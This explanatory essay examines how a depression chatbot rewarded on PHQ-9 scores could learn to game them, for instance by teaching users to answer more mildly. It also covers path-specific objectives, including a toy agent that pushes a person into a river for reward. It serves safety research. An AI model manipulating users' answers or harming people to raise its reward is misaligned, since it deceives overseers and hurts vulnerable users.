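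Interviews take a lot of time. Comparing two versions with 560 users each, enough to detect a one-point difference, would take 560 hours of interviewing if an equally sensitive interview lasted half an hour. Interviews still rely on what Ruth is willing to say, and people tend to disclose more on forms than face to face, according to *The contributions of focused attention and open monitoring in mindfulness-based cognitive therapy*.

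#### Reports from relatives

Ruth's sister may notice that Ruth has stopped answering calls, even if Ruth thinks she is doing well. *Barriers and facilitators to implementing measurement-based care for depression in Shanghai, China* reports that clinicians there often use families' accounts to judge whether a patient's depression has changed. A short form for a relative would cost little, but the developer would need Ruth's permission to send it, and many people use a chatbot because they don't want their family to know. The check would work least well for the most isolated users, who may have nobody to name.

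#### Behaviour

Phones and fitness trackers can record sleep, steps and time away from home without users having to judge their own mood. These data are sensitive, but they are cheap to collect once users agree to share them. They are also ambiguous. Ruth might stay at home for a week with flu, or walk more because her car has broken down.

Kirk and colleagues tested attachment more directly by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study. After a month of conversations, 44% did so, and they reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't. But goodbyes were also common with the most distant version, so some people may just have been polite. Measures like these are more useful for comparing versions than for judging one person.

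#### Follow-up after use has stopped

People are usually still using the chatbot when a later score is taken, so the score can't distinguish skills they have learned from comfort that lasts only while the app is available. To tell these apart, a developer could ask a random group of consenting users to take a four-week break and complete the PHQ-9 at the end. If they scored 3 points higher than users who kept using the chatbot, much of the benefit would depend on continued use. Users should know this, though it isn't always a fault, since many treatments work only while people take them.

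In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so a form sent too early might record passing disappointment. The larger problem is that a developer shouldn't take support away from someone at risk of suicide, but leaving such people out means learning nothing about the users for whom dependence would be most dangerous. Calling people who left by choice avoids this problem, but they may differ from those who stayed.

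#### A second instrument

The developer could also add a questionnaire that it has never used as a reward, ideally about something the PHQ-9 omits, such as loneliness, dependence on the chatbot or ability to work. Another depression scale would be a weaker check, because a chatbot that taught people to describe their troubles more mildly would lower scores on both scales.

Every extra question makes users less likely to finish. The second instrument also loses its value as a check if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions, since that is a slow form of training. A developer could rotate several instruments and reserve one for the final test before release.

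### What a widening gap would reveal

The two measures needn't agree perfectly. In *Longitudinal validation of the Maudsley 3-item visual analogue scale (M3VAS)*, changes on a short depression scale correlated with PHQ-9 changes at only 0.47 to 0.65, even though no chatbot was being rewarded for either. A gap between the two measures that grows as training continues is the warning sign.

In this invented example, a developer compares four successive versions with a group that has no chatbot. The figures are improvements in standard deviations:

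| Version | PHQ-9, used in training | Interview, never used in training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Both measures improve up to version 2. After that, the PHQ-9 keeps improving while the interview doesn't. With 560 people in each group and a correlation of 0.6 between the measures, chance would produce a gap of more than about 0.1 only one time in twenty, so the gaps for versions 3 and 4 are probably real. The fall in the interview result from 0.38 to 0.31 could easily be chance. The gap gives an earlier warning than the interview alone because both measures come from the same people, so much of the noise cancels out.

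A gap shows that something has changed, but it doesn't show what. The chatbot may have learned to influence patients' answers to the questionnaires, or it may have become very good at improving sleep and appetite while neglecting everything else. This kind of problem is well known in health services. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* repeats an anecdote about hospitals that had a target for how long patients waited on trolleys, so they removed the wheels and called the trolleys beds. This improved the waiting figures, but it would not have improved a measure of how soon patients saw a doctor.

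### Rewarding only the effect on symptoms

All these checks look for a problem after training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing the objective so that the model has no incentive to cause it. Applied to a questionnaire, their idea starts with two paths from the chatbot to the reward:

messages → symptoms → answers → reward

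messages → way of answering → answers → reward

Ordinary training rewards the chatbot for effects along both paths. A path-specific objective counts only the first. Let Y(s, z) be the score of someone with symptoms s and way of answering z. For Ruth, whose first score was 16, the two rewards are

ordinary: 16 − Y(s after the chatbot, z after the chatbot)

path-specific: 16 − Y(s after the chatbot, z without the chatbot).

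Suppose the chatbot helps Ruth sleep and also teaches her to discount her tiredness, and she scores 10. If she had the same symptoms but answered in her usual way, she would have rated tiredness 2 points higher and scored 12. The ordinary reward is 6, but the path-specific reward is 4 because it excludes the 2 points that came from teaching her to discount tiredness.

The paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay there no matter what it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

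To use this with Ruth, a developer would have to tell a change in her symptoms from a change in how she answers, and the distinction is unclear when she learns to judge herself less harshly. The developer would also have to measure her way of answering separately from her symptoms and estimate how her answering would have changed without the chatbot, which are both hard to do. The paper suggests predicting that change from a trusted alternative policy, using a rule for how people usually change, or assuming no change. Assuming no change is simplest, but it ignores that people usually report fewer symptoms the second time they fill out a form.

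Even unlimited experiments wouldn't settle the matter, because the reward requires the score Ruth would give if the chatbot had changed her symptoms but not her way of answering, and she is never in that position. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify such effects without further assumptions, though a simulation can supply them. A developer who could measure Ruth's symptoms independently of her answers could reward that measurement instead of the questionnaire score.

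Removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental influence either. The paper also reports a test of the method on a simulated recommender system that wasn't supposed to try to change users' interests. Their interests drifted less than with ordinary training, and recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Six weeks of talking about symptoms could likewise change how Ruth answers, whatever the chatbot is rewarded for.

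Both of the paper's tests used small artificial worlds, not language models. Related causal methods have since been applied to language models, but for other purposes. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) separates direct from indirect influences within a model's own reasoning, and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tries to make a reward model respond to what the user intended instead of to irrelevant features of the text. Neither traces an effect through a person, and a brief search found no language model trained with a path-specific objective for its influence on users, though someone may have tried it.
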